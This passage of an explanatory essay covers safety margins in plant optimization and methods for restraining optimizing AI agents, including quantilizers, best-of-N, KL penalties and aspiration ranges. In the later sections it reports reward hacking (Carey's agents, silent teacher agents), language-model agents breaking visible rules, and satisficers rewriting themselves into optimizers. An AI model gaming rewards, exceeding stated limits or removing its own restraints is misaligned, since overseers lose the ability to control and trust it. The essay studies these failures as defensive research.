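For the last step, a computer can draw 10,000 sets of errors from the assumed distributions and count the breaches of each limit. About 100 breaches per limit would confirm the arithmetic but not the distributions, because the test errors come from the same assumptions as the margin. Checking the distributions requires real errors, such as the differences between past estimates of a limit and later measurements of it.

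A plant may have only 30 such comparisons. If a margin is breached 5 percent of the time, there is still about a one in five chance that all 30 will show no breach. It takes about 300 comparisons without a breach to show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a breach is below 1 percent. An engineer may therefore never collect enough evidence to verify a 1 percent margin, even though calculating it takes only an afternoon.

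Vendors of predictive controllers face the same difficulty. Qin and Badgwell describe how engineers vary the main responses in the plant model and check in simulation that the controller still works, but add that even the most thorough simulation usually can't cover every scenario. In one product, the engineer specifies how uncertain the model is, and the software tunes the controller for the worst case within that range.

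### Protection against a chosen number of errors

A single limit can depend on hundreds of uncertain numbers. The most cautious approach assumes they are all wrong in the harmful direction at once. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim let the planner choose how many errors to guard against, a number they call Γ (gamma).

Suppose product j needs aⱼ units of cooling for each unit made, and could need up to dⱼ more. If the plan makes xⱼ units of it, the error can add up to dⱼxⱼ to the cooling load. The protected limit is then

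Σ aⱼxⱼ + (the sum of the Γ largest values of dⱼxⱼ) ≤ b,

where b is the available cooling. When Γ is zero, this is the original limit. When Γ equals the number of uncertain terms, it gives full worst-case protection. The problem remains a linear program, so ordinary planning software can solve it.

In the two-product plant, suppose the limits are exact, but each product could need up to 10 percent more cooling and power than estimated:

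| Errors guarded against in each limit | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | (60, 40) | 260 |
| One | (54.5, 40) | 244 |
| Both | (54.5, 36.4) | 236 |

Guarding against one error instead of both saves only 8 here, but the saving grows with the number of terms. Suppose 100 products share the cooling equally and each could need up to 10 percent more than estimated. Worst-case protection limits the plan to 90.9 of the 100 units. Bertsimas and Sim proved that if n errors are independent and as likely to be low as high, guarding against Γ of them keeps the chance of breaking the limit to at most e^(−Γ²/2n). With 100 products, guarding against 31 errors keeps this chance below 1 percent, and the plan can use 97 units. Protection takes up 3 units instead of 9 because it is very unlikely that nearly all the errors will be harmful at once.

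By the same formula, a limit with fewer than ten uncertain terms needs full protection to guarantee at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding it, so the two-product plant would still need full protection at that level. Bertsimas and Sim also derived a tighter bound, which they applied to choosing among 200 items under a weight limit, with each weight uncertain by 10 percent. Full protection reduced the value of the best selection by 5.5 percent, while keeping the chance of overload below 0.6 percent reduced it by only 1.5 percent. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had likewise found that protection worsened the solutions to their linear programs only slightly.

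The discount depends on the errors being independent. If one faulty meter made all 100 estimates 5 percent too low, the plan that appeared to use 97 units would need 101.8. The worst-case plan would need 95.5 and stay within the limit. Before choosing Γ, the planner should find out whether the estimates share a meter, a laboratory or an assumption, and guard against any shared error separately and in full.

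### When the errors are larger than expected

An optimizer uses up a tightened limit as completely as it used up the original one. In the two-product plant, it will use all 90.7 units of cooling, so the 9.3 units of margin are the only protection. If the true standard deviations are twice the engineer's estimates, the chance of breaking at least one limit is 23 percent instead of 2 percent.

The shape of the distribution matters most when the tolerance is very small. Suppose the errors have the estimated standard deviation but follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. If the margin is calculated from a normal distribution so that errors exceed it 1 percent of the time, they will actually exceed it 1.4 percent of the time, which is close enough for most purposes. If it is calculated for 0.01 percent,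 they will exceed it 0.38 percent of the time, which is 38 times as often as intended. A very small calculated risk is therefore unreliable unless someone has studied rare errors in particular.

The ethanol column shows that real data can depart from the normal distribution too. A normal distribution with the same averages and standard deviations would put 1 percent of the hand-controlled readings and 2 percent of the automatic ones below the limit. The actual figures were 4.2 and 4.3 percent. Muske and Finegan found that the hand-controlled readings clustered around two different values, and that the automatic readings were skewed toward low purity.

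Even an accurate error model goes out of date. Forbes and colleagues write that a predictive controller's performance deteriorates because of changes in feedstock, instruments, equipment and operating strategy. In a Japanese survey they cite, 33 percent of users called responding to this a major problem. *Advanced process control maintenance capital project management and continuous improvement*, a thesis, gives a typical lifespan of 18 to 48 months for advanced process control projects, in process units that last 20 to 30 years.

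An outdated model can make the back-off too small as well as reduce profit, which is the usual concern. Engineers should therefore recalculate the margin on a schedule and whenever the feedstock or equipment changes, even if the controller is still performing well.

### Hazards missing from the list

A calculated margin covers only the hazards included in the problem, and adding a margin can push the plan toward a hazard that was left out. Suppose the engineer adds the 9.3-unit margin to the cooling limit but treats the power limit as exact. The best plan moves from (60, 40) to (69.3, 21.4), because making less of the second product saves cooling and frees power to make more of the first. Suppose also that a vent can safely handle the fumes from only 65 units of the first product, but the problem omits this limit. Adding the cooling margin then takes the plan from 5 units below the vent's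 limit to 4.3 units above it.

The person at (50, 40) would have been 15 units below the vent's limit without knowing it existed. Running the whole plant more gently leaves room on every limit that depends on output, including unknown ones. An engineer can partly imitate this by also capping each product's output, or by keeping the plan within the range where the plant has already run safely.

Slow instrument faults are easy to leave off the list. Qin and Badgwell found that most predictive controllers detect a sensor that fails completely, but generally not one that drifts while its readings stay within the normal range. Suppose the density meter on the ethanol column read one percentage point too high. The automatic controller would keep the average reading at 74.54 percent while the true average was 73.54. Assuming a normal distribution, about 96 percent of the product would be below the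 limit. Under hand control, the true average would still be 78.82, almost five points above the limit, so the operators' margin would cover the fault even if they had never thought about the meter.

### A margin with a visible price

In the two-product plant, the calculated margins cost about 28 a day in lost output. A manager who sees the table of tolerances can work out that accepting a 5 percent chance of a breach instead of 1 percent would bring in another 8 a day. The gain is certain and appears in the next accounts, while the extra risk may not show for years. Drift can then happen through changes to a single number, without anyone changing how they work.

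In February 2008, Kårstø, a gas-processing plant in Norway, tested a predictive controller that raised the feed until some unit approached its capacity. Engineers gave each unit a back-off, which was a minimum spare capacity. Aske saw people adjust a back-off in both directions. During one test, the estimated spare capacity of a distillation column fell almost to zero, and engineers raised its back-off a little under three hours later.

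The next day, one of three compressors was down for maintenance, and the incoming gas became lighter, which put more load on the other two. The engineers reduced the compressors' back-off to maintain production. Aske notes that the compressors could run at this load, though doing so for long periods was not recommended. This was a short, supervised test and nothing went wrong. Still, the margin shrank just when the plant had less equipment to rely on, because that was when keeping the margin would have reduced output the most. Aske also reports that the project made it clearer that several units were running far from their limits, which is useful to know but also lets managers see where more production is available.

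An AI agent that sees both the tightened limit of 90.7 and the estimated limit of 100 might also decide that it can use the difference in an emergency. Some of the language-model agents that Ying and colleagues tested broke rules that were clearly visible to them. Showing the agent only the tightened limit would keep it from counting on the difference, but it then couldn't tell a small breach from a dangerous one.

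A written margin has an advantage over an operator's habit because others can check it, while a habit can disappear without leaving any record. An inspector can compare this year's tolerance with last year's, and a company can require approval from outside the operation before anyone changes the margin.

Operators sometimes restore a margin by setting such tight limits on the controller's variables that it has almost no room to optimize. The Chemical Engineer's *Switching off* describes this as the problem its author has seen most often with these controllers. Forbes and colleagues say that operators who don't understand a controller's actions may switch it off, possibly for the rest of the shift, or leave everything to it and blame it for every problem. An engineer who calculates a margin should therefore check the limits actually in force, which may be stricter than the calculated ones,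 and ask the operators why they changed them, since they may know about a problem that isn't in the model, such as a sticking valve.

### When the controller stops

The operators' cushion also allowed for their own slower and less steady control. A calculated back-off usually assumes the controller is working. According to Qin and Badgwell, two of the leading products switch themselves off immediately if a critical measurement fails, leaving operators to take over a plant running close to its limit. They may also be out of practice. The engineer quoted by Control Global says operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move the settings once a predictive controller does it for them.

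The ethanol column illustrates the danger. Suppose the controller stops while average purity is 74.54 percent, and the operators keep the same target but hold purity no steadier than they did before. If the readings are roughly normally distributed, about 41 percent will fall below the limit, compared with 4 percent under the controller. To get back to 4 percent, the operators would have to restore the whole margin of almost six percentage points, and the product would keep falling short until they did.

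The engineer can prepare for this by calculating two margins, one for automatic control and a wider one for control by hand. If the controller stops, the plant should move to the wider margin immediately and automatically. This doesn't reduce output while the controller is working, but it helps only if the plant can reach the wider margin before exceeding the limit. If a hazard develops faster than that, the plant has to keep the wider margin all the time.

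## Making the optimizer stop short of the best solution

Tightening a limit changes where an optimizer stops but not how hard it searches. Several researchers have tried to restrain the search itself, so that the agent settles for less than the best plan.

### An agent that accepts any good plan

The simplest design copies Simon's satisficer and accepts any plan that meets its aspiration level. In the two-product plant, the person who wanted a value of 230 stopped at (50, 40), which has a 1.2 percent chance of breaking at least one limit under the errors assumed earlier. A program with the same standard may do much worse. If it picks at random from all the plans worth at least 230, the chance is about 25 percent. If it checks corners one after another, as the simplex method does, it could stop at (80, 0), which uses all the power and has a 50 percent chance of breaking the power limit. Both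 programs are safer than an optimizer that chooses (60, 40), where the chance of breaking a limit is 75 percent, but both are much riskier than the person.

The standard for a good enough solution may also change. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Rosenfeld and Kraus of 98 programs that computer science students wrote for two optimization problems. The programs generally stopped searching on a variable once its value was good enough, but they often changed the threshold during the search, probably because the original goal had become unrealistic. Lowering a production target does not harm a safety margin, but a program that can also raise its target could use the margin up.

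Stuart Armstrong described a deeper problem with this approach in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A satisficer, meaning an agent that is content once its expected score reaches a target, may turn itself into an optimizer if it can rewrite its own program. An optimizer with the same objective would score at least as well on average, so becoming one is an easy way to reach the target.

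One reader gave an example of a satisficer that can meet its target only by becoming an optimizer. The agent wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips and enters a game that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8. If it wins, it can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. If it remains a satisficer, it will take the 9 after a win, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. If it turns itself into an optimizer before the toss, it will choose the 10 after a win, which raises its expected total to 9.

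Readers also pointed out that "want" is too strong, because an agent already sure of reaching its target gains nothing by changing. But it has no reason to avoid the change either. In the plant, an agent that must reach 230 could leave the job to planning software, since (60, 40) also meets the standard.

Another reply is to cap the number of paperclips that count rather than the expected number. A gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected total of 10, so it meets a target of 9 expected paperclips. If paperclips beyond the ninth count for nothing, the gamble is practically worthless. The designer could also score any total between 8 and 11 as 1 and anything else as 0, so that building a paperclip optimizer would miss the target. Armstrong answered that such an agent is an optimizer with a bounded objective. Like the agent that had to make 15 widgets, it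 could still go to extremes to be more certain of success.

Nobody in this exchange measured how often real agents make the switch, but an engineer can watch for it. If the standard is 230 and the accepted plans keep coming in at 260, either the agent or a tool it has called is optimizing.

### Drawing from the best tenth of human plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer, whose safety margin comes from what people would do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, for example the plans people would make, weighted by how likely they are to make each one. It ranks these plans by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, which is the best tenth when q = 0.1.

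The guarantee follows in two steps. Let D(a) be the probability that the base picks plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction q and scales up the rest so that the probabilities add to 1. No plan can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the expected harm from plan a, which can't be negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the plans gives

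Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If the base distribution is people's plans, which have a 1.2 percent chance of breaking a limit, and q is 0.1, the quantilizer's chance is at most 12 percent. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of bound on harm.

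Suppose the crew's records show that it ran plan (47, 40) six times in ten, (50, 40) three times in ten and (53, 40) one time in ten. On average, these plans have a 1.2 percent chance of breaking at least one limit.

| Planner | Average value | Chance of breaking a limit | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the crew (q = 1) | 226 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | 232 | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 239 | 7.9% | 12% |
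| Optimizer | 260 | 75% | None |

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer always runs (53, 40), which leaves 7 units of cooling unused, compared with the crew's average of 11.5. So its safety margin is within the range that people used, but near the low end.

A quantilizer also preserves safety margins that nobody wrote down. In the previous section, tightening only the cooling limit pushed the optimizer past an unlisted vent limit of 65 units of the first product. A quantilizer based on this crew would never make more than 53. The same reasoning answers part of Armstrong's argument. If people hand the planning to an optimizer once in a thousand times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most once in a hundred.

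### When the quantilizer's bound is useless

A smaller q brings more output and a weaker guarantee. At q = 0.012, the bound in the plant reaches 100 percent, so it rules nothing out. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a heap with one rotten apple, which is safe enough as long as the heap is large. The paper leaves open how to choose the acceptable risk, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

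Repeated choices can compound the increase in risk. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and people take each one time in a hundred, so they cause the disaster once in a million sequences. An agent that quantilizes each action separately with q = 0.1 could take each one time in ten and cause the disaster once in a thousand sequences. Quantilizing whole sequences instead keeps the risk to at most ten times the human rate, but it requires a base distribution over whole sequences, and a plant may have few records of those.

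The base can also drift if the software adds the quantilizer's plans to the records and later draws only on recent ones, because the crew's cautious plans then drop out. Once every recent plan is (53, 40), the base has a 7.9 percent chance of breaking a limit, and the bound for q = 0.1 rises from 12 to 79 percent. The records should therefore keep human plans separate from the quantilizer's.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, examined objectives that leave out benefits as well as harms. Suppose half the crew's plans include an unrecorded inspection that prevents accidents, and the other half skip it to make more product. The crew's average record may look good because the inspections make up for the risks, but the top tenth of plans by output could all skip the inspection. Carey proved that if the omitted effects can be arbitrarily good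 or bad, only exact imitation of the base has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from true performance. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right, and the trained agent stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned reward for leaning, and the trained agent fell over. In the third, a pinball game, a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

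Quantilizers beat the fully optimizing agents on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of people, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those two, pinball, was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee, so the guarantee was a poor guide to where the method would help. The theorem assumes the exact distribution of human play, but the programs had only samples of it and learned an approximation of the top fraction.

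If a quantilizer breaches the safety margin at a rate clearly above 1/q times the human rate, or produces a plan that no person would make, then either it isn't working as designed or its base distribution no longer describes what people do.

### Choosing among many sampled answers

In a discussion of risk-averse AI published by Forethought, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem. A developer can get similar behaviour from a language model without further training by drawing several answers from it and limiting how much optimization goes into choosing among them.

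In best-of-N sampling, the model produces N answers and a second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, picks the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes this as perhaps the most widely used method of its kind. Nothing restrains the choice, so as N grows, the search eventually finds answers that the scoring model overrates.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analysed a small change to best-of-N: picking at random from the top N/M answers, where M is a fixed number, instead of returning the top answer. This approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

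The difference shows up with rare plans. Suppose a model trained on the crew's work proposes (60, 40) once in a thousand times, and never anything worth more:

| Plans sampled | Best of N picks (60, 40) | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |

Sriraman and Block measured quality by how often people would prefer the chosen answer to an ordinary one. They proved that best-of-N is close to the best possible method by this measure if the developer picks the right N. If N is too large, the guarantee for best-of-N gets worse, but the guarantee for their version doesn't. They expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method where developers don't need this property, since both methods need tuning.

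*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes changing the score instead, by subtracting a penalty that is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. With either method, the developer should have people rate a sample of the chosen answers. If their ratings fall while the scoring model's scores rise, the search has become too strong for the score to be reliable.

### A price on leaving the reference policy

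Developers already restrain most language models during training with the penalty described earlier, β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The reference policy is usually the model before reinforcement learning. In the example with three plans, lowering β from 20 to 2 cut the average margin from 17.3 units to 0.3.

Unlike a quantilizer, this penalty puts no fixed cap on how much more likely a plan can become. The formula in *GARDO* (2025) implies that the best solution multiplies the odds of one plan against another by exp(difference in reward/β). If a plan is worth 30 more than its rival, its odds against that rival rise by a factor of about 400 when β = 5 and more than 3 million when β = 2.

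A developer can instead set a ceiling on the total KL divergence, but a ceiling may also allow large changes in behavior. Making an agent certain to do something that the reference does with probability p requires a divergence of ln(1/p) nats. A divergence of 4.4 nats is therefore enough to make a 1.2 percent event certain, and 10 nats is enough for an event with a chance of 1 in 22,000.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tried budgets of 10 and 20 nats. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral served as both the student and the reference policy. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum.

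The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. Switching to silence used much of the budget in the first few turns, but staying silent used little after that, because Mixtral also assigns a high probability to silence once a conversation has gone quiet. The agents with 10 nats did the same, but less completely. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained model over the 10-nat agents 84.7 percent of the time and over the 20-nat agents 88.7 percent of the time. Lengthening the conversations while keeping the total budget the same didn't make silence less frequent.

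Human teachers almost certainly don't respond to a student with repeated silence even once in 22,000 conversations. The agent had stayed close to a model of people, but its behaviour was far from how people behave. Cohen and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that a careful predictor can't rule out simple behaviour in situations it has never seen, even if the people it learned from would never behave that way. A strong agent can look for such situations and exploit the predictor's uncertainty. The theory concerns an idealized predictor that nobody can build, but in the experiment the agent exploited a real one in the same way.

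Their proposed remedy is a reference that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person would give it. When the plausible models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. They proved that, with high probability, the agent is at least as close to the real person as it is to this reference. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute the reference.

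*Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends measuring distance with the χ² divergence instead, applied to how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Making an event of probability p certain gives a divergence of 1/p − 1, which is about 82 for the 1.2 percent event and about 22,000 for the event with 10 nats. The penalty for rare behaviour thus becomes far larger relative to that for common behaviour. In four realistic settings, this penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual one.

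The right penalty strength is hard to choose. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a strong penalty keeps the agent from doing much better than a poor reference, while a weak one lets it exploit errors in the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the penalty greatly helped agents trained on an ordinary learned reward but was unnecessary when the reward was designed not to overrate unfamiliar answers.

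Some developers periodically replace the reference with the latest version of the agent. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that k rounds of training with such resets lead to the same best policy as one round with a penalty k times weaker. Ten rounds at β = 20 would then have the effect of β = 2, which left almost no margin in the three-plan example. True reward in the paper's experiments was still higher with resets than without them, so resets can improve performance, but they can't be relied on to preserve the original margin.

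To catch a failing penalty, developers should check the divergence at each step as well as the total. Cohen and colleagues found a burst of divergence at the start, followed by monotonous behaviour that added little divergence per step. Measuring distance from the original model as well as from the latest reference would reveal drift that accumulates when the reference is reset.

### Aiming for a range

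In *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research argues that powerful agents shouldn't optimize anything, because nobody can define human welfare precisely enough for them to optimize it safely. An agent should instead get a reasonable range for some measurable result and aim to land anywhere inside it.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, a paper that Heitzig co-wrote, turned this into an algorithm. The agent has a model of its environment and a target range for one or more totals, such as output and cooling used. With a single total, each step works roughly like this:

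1. The agent picks an action freely, by any rule the designer likes.
2. If that action would put the expected total outside the range, the agent also picks a counteracting action that would shift the total the other way.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that keep the average in the range and make the free action as likely as possible.
4. It acts, observes the result and works out a new range for the remaining steps.

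If the model is right and some policy can meet the original target, the expected total is guaranteed to fall within the range. Because the agent is free to choose among actions, it can also consider safety criteria. For example, it can prefer actions similar to those people take, or avoid states from which a malfunction could make events very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against optimizing these criteria too, and suggest using them only to make some actions more likely than others.

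As with a cost budget, the average can meet the target even if some days are dangerous. Suppose the plant's target is a value of 230, and the agent freely picks (40, 40), which is worth 200. It could balance this with (60, 40), worth 260, by running each plan half the time. The average would be 230, but the chance of breaking a limit on a given day would be about 37 percent, compared with 1.2 percent at (50, 40). Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the variance of the total low, which would favour (50, 40) here. A designer could also include cooling and power in the target, but limiting only their averages would allow the same alternation.

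An agent given a target range can still try to be as certain as possible of hitting it. Heitzig proposes asking for a probability of success well below 100 percent, so that the agent has no reason to pursue certainty. One commenter on the agenda objected that the real problem is a capable agent with the wrong goals, whether or not it optimizes. Heitzig agreed that avoiding optimization isn't enough for safety, but replied that people might survive an agent that turned a tenth of the world into paperclips.

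The numerical tests by Dima and colleagues measured computing effort, which grew roughly in proportion to the number of totals, but not the harm the agents did. Someone running such an agent should plot its daily results as well as their average. If the average stays at 230 while the daily results spread towards 200 and 260, the agent is meeting its target by alternating between those extremes.

### A minimum standard for harmlessness

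*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models as they write. Its method, SITAlign, makes answers as helpful as possible while keeping other qualities, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. To choose the harmlessness threshold, the researchers had a model answer test prompts and scored the answers on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so the researchers set the threshold at −12.

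On a set of safety-related prompts, SITAlign did 22.3 percent better on helpfulness than an earlier method that maximizes a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness score is how often GPT-4 rated a method's answer at least as good as a baseline model's. SITAlign also met the harmlessness threshold, but it lost some of the earlier method's margin above that threshold in exchange for the gain in helpfulness.

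Because SITAlign still maximizes helpfulness, the best answers lie at the threshold wherever helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. The threshold also applies to an average over the possible next words. Even in the original test, some answers above −12 were harmful. The researchers leave open whether the method reduces over-optimization. If answers start to cluster just above −12 and human judges find more than about one in ten of them harmful, the score no longer measures harmlessness well enough to serve as a threshold.

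### When restraint costs the operator money

All these designs give up some score, so a competitor can gain by removing the restraint. Selection may then favour firms with the thinnest safety margins, as with human satisficers. But a small loss of output can greatly reduce risk. In the plant, moving from (60, 40) to (50, 40) costs 30 a day and lowers the chance of breaking a limit from 75 percent to 1.2 percent. A firm that pays for its own breaches would choose (50, 40) over (60, 40) whenever a breach costs more than about 41 a day.

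The reply is weaker for small steps. A firm already at (50, 40) can move to (52, 40), gain 6 a day and raise its risk only to 4.5 percent. The move is a net loss only if a breach costs more than about 180 a day. A firm whose breaches cost 100 would therefore give up part of the margin, although it would stay away from the corner. If the firm pays only a tenth of the damage and its neighbours bear the rest, it has a reason to stay at (50, 40) only when total damage exceeds about 1,800 a day. Voluntary restraint is thus least reliable where accidents mainly hurt other people, and a regulator would have to require it in those cases.

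Customers can also prefer a restrained optimizer when the score is a poor measure of what they want. Carey's optimizing agents earned high rewards but did badly at the actual tasks, so a buyer who tested them would have preferred a quantilizer. This doesn't help in the plant, where the extra output is real and the lost margin is hard to see. Heitzig's agenda includes studying populations that mix optimizing and non-optimizing agents, and finding ways for the non-optimizers to cooperate to punish the optimizers.

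A firm can loosen any of these restraints by changing one number, just as it can with a calculated margin, so an inspector should ask for the history of q, β or the target range.
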